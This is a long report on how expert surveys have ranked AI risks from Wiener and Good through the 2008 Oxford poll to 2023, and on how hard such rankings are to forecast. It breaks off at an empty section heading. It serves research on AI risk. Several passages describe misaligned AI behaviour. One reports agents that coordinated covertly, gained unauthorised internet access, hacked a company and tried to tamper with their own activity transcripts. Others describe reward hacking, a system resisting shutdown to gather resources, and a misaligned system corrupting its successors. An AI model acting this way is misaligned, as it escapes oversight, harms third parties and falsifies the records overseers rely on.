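# How experts' ranking of AI risks has changed, and how far the next change can be forecast

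## Defining experts, risks and rankings

AI risk is the possibility that developing or using artificial intelligence leads to harm. The harms researchers consider range from a scoring formula that treats some patients worse than others to human extinction. Since the 1950s, researchers have changed their minds more than once about which of these matters most. A government or funder planning several years ahead would like to know what experts will worry about next. That is hard to forecast, partly because it is hard to tell what they worry about most today.

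In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. A year earlier, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. These researchers mentioned malicious use most often, in 10.6% of answers, when an open question asked for the one thing that worried them most. When they ticked items on a ready-made list, disinformation came first.

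These results don't contradict each other, because which AI risk experts rank first depends on the group of experts, the list of risks and the measure. In this report, the leading risk is the one that a stated group ranks first on a stated measure at a stated date. It is displaced when the same group ranks another risk first on the same measure.

### Which experts

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They looked for sceptics, and the academics they interviewed doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. Still, people who publish on a subject tend to think it important, so 20 out of 25 interviewees can't be taken to represent 80% of AI researchers.

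O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much broader group. They contacted people with AI papers on a preprint server, whatever the papers' topics, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, required at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Their 272 participants knew a lot about harms, but only nine reported working at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists one survey sent to a narrower group of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied.

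Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked machine-learning authors for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered nearly the same question, and the median was in the 40–60% band before the event began. Some of that gap probably comes from the different wording, the use of answer bands and the two years between the surveys. But the audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk on AI extinction, so it was not a random sample of any wider group.

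### The families of risk

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whatever the cause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that shows signs of both, though it was far from catastrophic. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

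Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example by getting a model to help design a virus. Chan and colleagues point out that defence against a virus is slow because the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Power concentration means that AI gives a few companies, states or people lasting control over others. A ruler who can automate much of the army and civil service needs fewer willing soldiers and officials. Job loss and inequality is the more familiar worry that an employer hands office work to an AI system, the staff lose their income, and the gains go to whoever owns the system.

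Present-day harms, also called near-term harms, are already occurring and include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and false information. One participant in Saeri and colleagues' study gave the example of a statistical formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants.

The last family is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Anthropic, a frontier AI company, reports that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The fear is that better systems will do more of the research and produce still better systems, in a feedback loop that fits years of progress into months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

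The families run into each other. A scam with a cloned voice is misuse and also a present-day harm. For anyone who wants a clean ranking, though, automated AI research is the worst case. Chan and colleagues describe how it could feed nearly everything else:

- Biological attacks, cyberattacks and job disruption could arrive sooner, with less time to prepare.
- As people drop out of the research process they could lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice faults, and a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. That is a route to loss of control.
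- Whoever gets there first could out-think the institutions that are supposed to restrain them, which is a route to power concentration.

In 18 of the 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found the view that automated AI research amplifies all the other risks. It seems to be both a risk and a cause of risks. A researcher who fears it because it might lead to loss of control could honestly classify it as either.

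### The list decides what can win

The most thorough list of AI risks so far is *The AI Risk Repository*, by researchers at MIT and their collaborators (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; since extended). It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 categories under seven headings: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 categories. The frameworks also used terms inconsistently. For example, "privacy" could mean that a model leaks details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance.

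Saeri and colleagues used these 24 categories in their study. In a supplement, they describe the list as designed to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues write that it is not. Saeri and colleagues also concede that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both" the "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" categories.

Automated AI research has no category of its own. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes "AI development" alongside deception, persuasion, cyber-offence and several others. This matters for forecasting because automated AI research could not take first place on this list, however alarmed a panel became about it. The alarm might raise the score for dangerous capabilities or for "competitive dynamics" (the race between developers or states), or it might not change any score.

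### What a survey can ask

Some surveys ask for a probability of catastrophe, but the threshold for catastrophe varies widely. Saeri and colleagues set it at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, whereas a forecasting tournament they compare their study with used 800 million deaths. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities because, in their view, it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace and colleagues, who do ask for probabilities, grant that AI researchers have no known forecasting skill, but defend the answers as educated guesses worth having alongside other evidence.

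A looser measure is level of concern. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 86% of respondents gave "substantial" or "extreme" concern to the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. However, respondents could rate all eleven "extreme", and their answers don't show whether they thought a scenario especially likely or especially bad.

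Asking people for their top three risks makes them choose between risks. Saeri and colleagues let each participant pick up to three of the 24 risks, without ordering them, because pilot testers had found it artificial to rank beyond the top few.

Expected severity takes more work. Participants in the same study divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the average level, weighted by those points, gives a score. Suppose an expert puts all 100 points for one risk on level 3. For another risk the same expert puts 50 points on level 1 and 50 on level 5. The scores are equal:

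1.00 × 3 = 3.0

0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 5 = 3.0

Yet the first risk has no chance of catastrophe and the second has an even chance. The levels also cover very unequal ranges. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths and level 4 goes up to a million, so a score of this kind is not an expected number of victims. Rankings by concern and by severity can differ within a single study. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among participants' top concerns and twentieth by severity. This may be partly because participants could choose their top three concerns from all 24 risks but rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise.

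Open-text questions avoid a ready-made list of risks, but researchers must then sort the answers into categories, and their choice of categories can determine which risk ranks first. O'Donovan and colleagues coded "malicious use" (10.6%) separately from "misuse" (9.9%), by which they meant incorrect or inappropriate use. They also had separate codes for alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment. Those five codes add up to 12%, which would rank above malicious use, though the true figure would be lower if some answers carried two of the codes. Combining malicious use and misuse instead would put that category well ahead.

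Finally, researchers can ask where money or effort should go. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it now has, but such answers depend on how much priority respondents think it already gets. Ratings of importance don't show where respondents would direct effort either. In the same survey, a majority called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. People may fear a risk and still think extra money would be better spent elsewhere if nobody knows how to reduce it.

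### Medians, pluralities and famous names

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20% because the highest answer pulls it up. If that expert changes their answer to 12%, the mean drops to 6% and the median stays the same. Real answers are skewed in the same way. For the extinction question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

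Choosing the mean instead of the median can reverse a ranking. If all five experts give a second risk 10%, it ranks above the first by median but below it by mean.

Consensus means that most experts agree, and a strict definition sets a threshold in advance. For some questions, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings to lie within one point of the median, with a majority exactly on it. A plurality is just the most common choice. Malicious use was the most common answer to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question, at about one in ten, which is a plurality but far from a consensus. A headline such as "AI researchers fear malicious use most" would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

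Other evidence comes from publicly prominent experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that many of the best-known figures in AI signed a statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI research has 22 authors, including the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such documents are good evidence of what influential people will publicly endorse, and may well shape what others think, but nobody selected the signatories or authors as a sample of experts.

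O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize this contrast, since only 3.4% of the answers to their open question named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The figure is evidence that existential risk is not prominent among researchers' concerns, but not that researchers dismiss it. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance, as the median respondent did in the other survey, and still name fraud or fake news as their main worry.

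### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study questions experts in several anonymous rounds, in which they see each other's reasons and may revise their answers, whereas most surveys collect only one answer per person. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds. In September 2025, participants gave ratings and, if they wished, written reasons. In October, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings, the comments with names removed, and summaries of those comments. Participants' earlier answers were already filled in, and they could change any of them. In November, they repeated the process using the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

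Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and exchanging reasons resolves disagreements that arise only because participants read a definition differently. What remains should be closer to real disagreement, and in this study much remained, especially about how much probability to give the most extreme outcomes. However, the method cannot show whether the group is right, and seeing a chart of other people's answers may draw some participants towards the middle even if no argument has persuaded them. The final figures also come from people who have read each other's arguments, so a difference between these figures and those of a one-shot survey is not reliable evidence that opinion has changed, even without a framing effect (a difference in answers caused by the wording of a question).

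### What a forecastable question must specify

Nobody could settle the question "Will automated AI research be the experts' top AI risk by 2028?" To turn it into one that two people could bet on, a forecaster has to write down:

- The expert group, with its rule for admission. "Authors at major machine-learning conferences" will do and "leading experts" will not.
- The list of risks, with the definition of each entry. If automated AI research has no entry, the answer is already no. For an open-text question, the coding scheme takes the place of the list.
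- The measure, down to the exact wording, the choice of median, mean or share of respondents, and what happens in a tie.
- The date, and whether it refers to when the experts answer or when the results appear. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents answered in the summer of 2024, and the paper is from March 2026.
- The source of resolution: the named survey or report that will decide the matter, and a rule for what happens if it never appears. Saeri and colleagues suggest tracking expert judgement over time, which is no guarantee that anybody will do it.

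## What experts feared from the 1950s to 2013

Nobody surveyed AI researchers about risk at regular intervals before 2016. The earlier record consists of essays, a few one-off polls and the conclusions of two meetings. From these we can tell fairly well what people worried about, but not reliably what worried them most.

### Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early and clear account of misalignment. In a 1960 essay, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. Its programmers have to define winning, and if their definition leaves out something the country cares about, the machine may win by that definition and still ruin the country. Wiener thought people couldn't count on being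 able to intervene, because the machine might act faster than they could understand its actions. He concluded that they should make sure, before starting the machine, that its purpose is the one they really want.

The usual reply was that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. Wiener thought learning machines had already made this false, and he could point to the draughts program written by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer. Michie (1973) wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that the program eventually played like a good county player and far better than Samuel did. Samuel disagreed with Wiener and published a refutation of Wiener's essay in the same journal.

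Wiener warned of both misalignment and unemployment but never ranked the two, so neither can be called his leading risk. In a 1950 book, he predicted that automatic factories would bring unemployment worse than that of the 1930s.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects his statements. In 1959 Good reasoned that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he wrote that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then build the equivalent of a baby, and for a little more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical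 one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his estimate for an "ultraintelligent" machine was 1994, plus or minus ten years.

I. J. Good mostly looked forward to machines designing better machines. He expected that they would take over the problems of science and that nobody would need to work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, notes that Good's best-known paper on the subject mentions only briefly the possibility that the human race becomes redundant. Researchers now fear the same mechanism under the name of automated AI research, but the idea was around for decades before many of them feared it.

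Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a worry that did not depend on machines being highly intelligent. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' own sentences back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it so readily, and that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automated therapy. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should not let computers make certain judgements, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers become able to. *Good Data Going Bad*, a 1980s computing column, also summarises his points that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension and that the market was deciding which of them people adopted.

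Burck (1964) had already described this fear in a *Fortune* article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* The worry was that a computer's neat, clean decisions would tempt people to give up the important ones, including moral ones. Burck added that this worry would be academic if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgement would then be superior too. Burck thus saw delegating as dangerous because computers judge worse than people, whereas Weizenbaum thought some decisions should stay with people however well computers judge. On Weizenbaum's view, better computers make the problem worse because they make delegating more attractive.

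### Lake Como and the polls of 1972 and 1973

In June 1972, ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, had organised the meeting. Powell found an unpublished outline of the discussion in the archives, and the list of dangers in it looks surprisingly modern:

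- loss of control, because people can no longer understand complex systems
- loss of freedom, as decisions pass from people to machines
- automated networks that run cities and disregard human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs", and better tools for detecting, persuading and coercing citizens
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

The list already included, in some form, most of the families of risk in today's surveys. But the group did not rank them, and in its signed conclusion it recommended no action because the technology needed more time to develop. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it was too early even to speculate.

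Powell doubts that caution was the whole reason. When Michie planned the meeting in April 1971, he described it entirely in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers. By the time it took place, it covered benefits about as much as risks. In the meantime, the Lighthill report, a British government review of AI, had begun to threaten Michie's funding, and Powell suggests that this may have changed his priorities. If so, the fears researchers wrote down changed because of money, not because anyone had learned something new about the risks.

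Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the future of the field, with one copy for the first day and one for the last. He then used it for a larger poll, published in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. When asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, roughly half of those who answered called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents expected that achieving the field's goals would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

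Michie gave no exact counts for the takeover question, and later writers disagree about the size of the sample. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* lists 63 respondents. On when computers would match adult human intelligence, Muehlhauser reports that 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years and 42% answered more than 50. A later survey paper prints the same results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. Those figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of respondents, not percentages.

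If most of the sample answered the takeover question, around thirty computer scientists in 1972 considered takeover at least a substantial risk, although most of the sample didn't expect human-level machines for decades. That number is surprisingly high for a fear often associated with the 2010s. The answers don't show that takeover was the leading concern in 1972, because the question named only one risk, and someone who called it substantial might have been far more worried about jobs.

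The other poll was a Delphi study of 41 AI experts, run in three rounds. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) listed 21 hypothetical AI products and asked the experts when prototypes and commercial versions would appear, and how possible and how desirable the products' applications and consequences were. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) described the results for engineers.

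The harms described in the 1974 article correspond closely to the products it forecast. The experts expected prototype factory robots by about 1980. These might displace production workers, a "potentially serious" economic and social problem. A typewriter that takes dictation might displace secretaries. Governments might use automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face to monitor individuals. The more general concerns include less contact between people, complete dependence on machines for tasks such as economic forecasting, and fewer people making decisions. The authors also worried about children getting in the way of strong, fast, unpredictable robots, and proposed a review board like those in medicine.

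A machine takeover of human affairs is not among these harms, probably because the 41 experts were judging typewriters and factory robots, not because they thought takeover far-fetched. Michie surveyed people in the same small field at nearly the same time and asked about takeover directly, and about half of those who answered thought it a real risk.

The article also gives no vote counts for the harms, so readers can't use it to rank them. Firschein and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. When the experts rated their own expertise, true experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so nearly everyone came out as moderately expert.

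### The 1980s

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser attributes this partly to embarrassment over failed predictions, and he found no further survey of experts on when human-level AI would arrive until 2005. The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. These programs might replace some clerks, but nobody expected them to seize power. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

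In 1984 Nils Nilsson, a leading American AI researcher, wrote about what would happen to people's incomes if machines did much of their work. *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl, 1985) collected essays by Nilsson, Margaret Boden and others, and its subtitle listed military impacts before economic and societal ones. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Rosenberg, 1988) discussed four technologies then leaving the laboratory (expert systems, image processing, robotics and language understanding) and four social issues: work, privacy, decision-making and social organisation.

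Military computing and unreliable software were in practice one worry, a form of loss of control that did not require an intelligence explosion. The United States was planning a missile defence that would depend on enormous programs that had to make decisions within minutes. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project. He argued that nobody could trust such software, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that AI techniques would not help.

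There is no way to tell which of these concerns AI researchers ranked first in the 1980s. Rosenberg chose four issues out of many, and Parnas wrote about the project he knew. A historian could count articles by subject, but that would measure what editors printed as much as what researchers feared.

### Oxford, 2008

The first real ranking comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) tied as the most likely causes, at 5% each. The median was 4% for all wars together and 2% for an engineered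 pandemic.

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied only on the risk of extinction. The respondents, who had travelled to Oxford to think about catastrophes, gave higher odds to nanotechnology weapons for a disaster that kills at least a million people, with a median of 25% against 10% for AI.

Nanotechnology later fell in the ranking, probably because atom-by-atom manufacturing didn't arrive while AI and biotechnology kept producing results. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology. Nobody repeated the poll, so there is no way to date the decline or check whether the original participants changed their minds. Some may still put the risk at 5% but have had no occasion to say so.

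This was a change in how specialists ranked technologies, not in how they ranked AI risks against each other. Still, it shows that specialists can rank a danger joint first and stop doing so within about a decade, without an accident or a decisive refutation.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

Mainstream AI researchers were much calmer. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the panel's three working groups, which covered near-term opportunities and concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical questions.

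In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Panel members suggested that the field explain to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. In a later set of lecture slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls a general feeling that AI needed careful study but not urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and the panel found them alarmist.

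A poll from 2006 may help explain the calm. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants estimated when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 50 were "more than 50 years" and another 50 were "never". People who gave either answer had little reason to worry about superintelligence.

The panel is good evidence of what a group of eminent researchers would sign in 2009, but weaker evidence about the field, because Horvitz and his co-chair did not draw a sample of its researchers. The panel played down one family of risks but didn't name a leading risk. Separate working groups handled near-term and long-term questions, so members probably never had to weigh one against the other.

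### Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out how widespread the fear of superintelligence was. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often sceptical of large claims
- AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were committed to that goal and mostly did technical work
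- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers
- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI

They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that such a machine would exist. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

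| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean for "on balance bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The overall 18% for existential catastrophe depends heavily on who replied. The AGI participants were a fifth of the people invited and two fifths of those who answered, and they were the most worried. Weighting each group by the number of invitations instead of replies gives:

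(88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) / 549 ≈ 12%

Even this assumes that the people who didn't reply would have answered like those who did. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the two more worried groups, whose members knew who was asking. Some people refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, and three did. All three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's mean. This is some evidence against the worry that non-respondents were sceptics, but three people are too few to settle the question.

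The percentages are also means, so a few very pessimistic answers could account for much of them. Still, 29 of the most-cited people in AI gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, four years after the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public. Opinion may have begun to change, or the panel's members might have given similar numbers in 2009 if Horvitz had asked for them, since someone can call an outcome unlikely and still give it 8%.

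Müller and Bostrom asked how bad things might be but not what would cause the harm. One respondent suggested in the comments, which appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, that the machines might act on the world by manipulating people, but doubted that this would happen.

### What can be ranked

Only the Oxford poll produced a leading risk before 2013, and its result was a tie. No group ranked the same list of risks in two different years, so the period provides no data on how often one leading risk replaces another.

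| Date | Group | Leading concern | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1971 | Individual writers | No ranking recoverable. Wiener feared unemployment and machines with the wrong purpose. Good described an intelligence explosion, mostly as a benefit. | Clear on what each man thought, almost nothing on the field |
| June 1972 | Ten participants at Lake Como | No ranking recoverable. The outline in Powell lists loss of control, misuse by rulers and international competition, among others. | Good for the list, none for the order |
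| 1972 | 67 computer scientists polled by Michie | No ranking recoverable. About half of those answering thought takeover more than a negligible risk. | Moderate for takeover, which was the only risk of its kind in the poll |
| 1973 | 41 AI experts polled by Firschein and colleagues | No ranking recoverable. Job displacement, surveillance and dependence on machines recur. | Weak, with no vote counts for harms |
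| 1974–2007 | AI researchers and critics | No ranking recoverable. Work, privacy, delegated judgement and military software are prominent in the 1980s. | Weak, from individual books and reports |
| July 2008 | Participants in the Oxford conference | Superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, tied at 5% for extinction before 2100 | A real ranking, but informal, from a self-selected group, and across technologies |
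| 2008–2009 | 25 members of the AAAI panel | No ranking recoverable. The panel was sceptical about loss of control. | Good for the panel, weak for the field |
| 2012–2013 | 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom | No ranking recoverable. The mean probability of existential catastrophe was 18%, given high-level machine intelligence. | Moderate for the level of worry, none for its causes |

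## How misalignment and present-day harms became leading concerns, 2014–2023

Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In January 2015 both were on the organising committee of a conference in Puerto Rico that gave the subject a three-hour session. They may not have changed their minds, but leading AI researchers were now willing to travel to discuss the topic. Over the same years, other researchers collected evidence that AI systems already in use treated some people worse than others. By 2023, people from the two groups were arguing in public about which danger deserved attention.

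### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico meeting

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that brought misalignment to a wide audience. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, compress its argument into three steps:

- Progress in AI will at some point be sudden, and will produce a single system that pursues goals and can dominate the rest of the world.
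- Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to an existential catastrophe.
- So building it will end in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

Bostrom supported the second step, which is the least obvious, with two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily kinder. Instrumental convergence means that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as getting more resources and staying switched on. In Bostrom's example, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone who interferes. Telling it to make one million paperclips and then shut down doesn't solve the problem, because it can never be completely certain of its count and so has a reason to keep counting with all the resources it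 can get.

These ideas predate 2014. Wiener had worried about badly defined goals in 1960, and Bostrom had published the paperclip example in 2003. By 2014, the audience and the technology had changed. Burden and colleagues suggest that the book's publicity, including praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, helped to attract researchers and money. They also credit deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had been producing striking results since 2012. The book and the technology became prominent at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

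The Puerto Rico meeting took place six months after the book appeared. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers AI's effects on the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The organisers barred journalists and let nobody share a participant's remarks without permission. Attendees included Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, several eminent professors, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about dangerous superintelligence since the early 2000s.

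An open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed within days. More than 11,000 people eventually signed it, including Horvitz, Selman, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", and on economics, law and security. The letter contains neither the word "extinction" nor "superintelligence", and people could sign it whether they worried about faulty self-driving cars or expected the end of the world. That probably helps explain why so many prominent people signed, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of which risk a person ranked first. LeCun later became one of the best-known sceptics about extinction from AI, without contradicting anything in the letter.

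Musk pledged $10 million after seeing who had signed the letter. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced the first awards that July, about $7 million from Musk and the funder Open Philanthropy for 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. One project, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded, studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others were about getting AI systems to explain their decisions, limiting economic damage and keeping weapons under human control. So this first programme for AI safety also paid for work on more immediate harms. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained at the time that the *Terminator* films' scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". In 2023, critics made a similar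 complaint about the institute.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Many researchers were still unconvinced by concerns about long-term AI risk. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four of the White House's symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, and recalls in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016) that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. But Conn noticed that when they described their own research, they often discussed control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced systems too.

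Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, found a way round the resistance. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other technical mistakes. Their five problems all apply to an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot earns a reward only for moving a box, so it knocks over a vase that is in the way.
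- Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask the staff about every object it finds, and has to work out for itself that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone isn't.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

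In the first two cases, the objective is wrong. In the third, it is right but impractical to check often. In the last two, the problem is how the robot learns.

The vase and the paperclips illustrate the same mistake, an objective that leaves out most of what people care about. But Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss it without invoking superintelligence, which could lead to needlessly speculative arguments. They also said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and economic effects. Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

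Researchers could now run experiments on misalignment. Burden and colleagues describe *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tests from 2017 in which simple programs move around a grid and can earn rewards by cheating or causing side effects. The leading algorithms of the time did badly. A student could publish on problems like these without an opinion on human extinction. The growth of the field is therefore good evidence that misalignment had become a respectable research topic, but weaker evidence that researchers feared it more than other risks.

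Dedicated teams followed at DeepMind, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Even so, Burden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that only hundreds of people were working on the existential risks. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team on aligning superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

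### Harms in systems already in use

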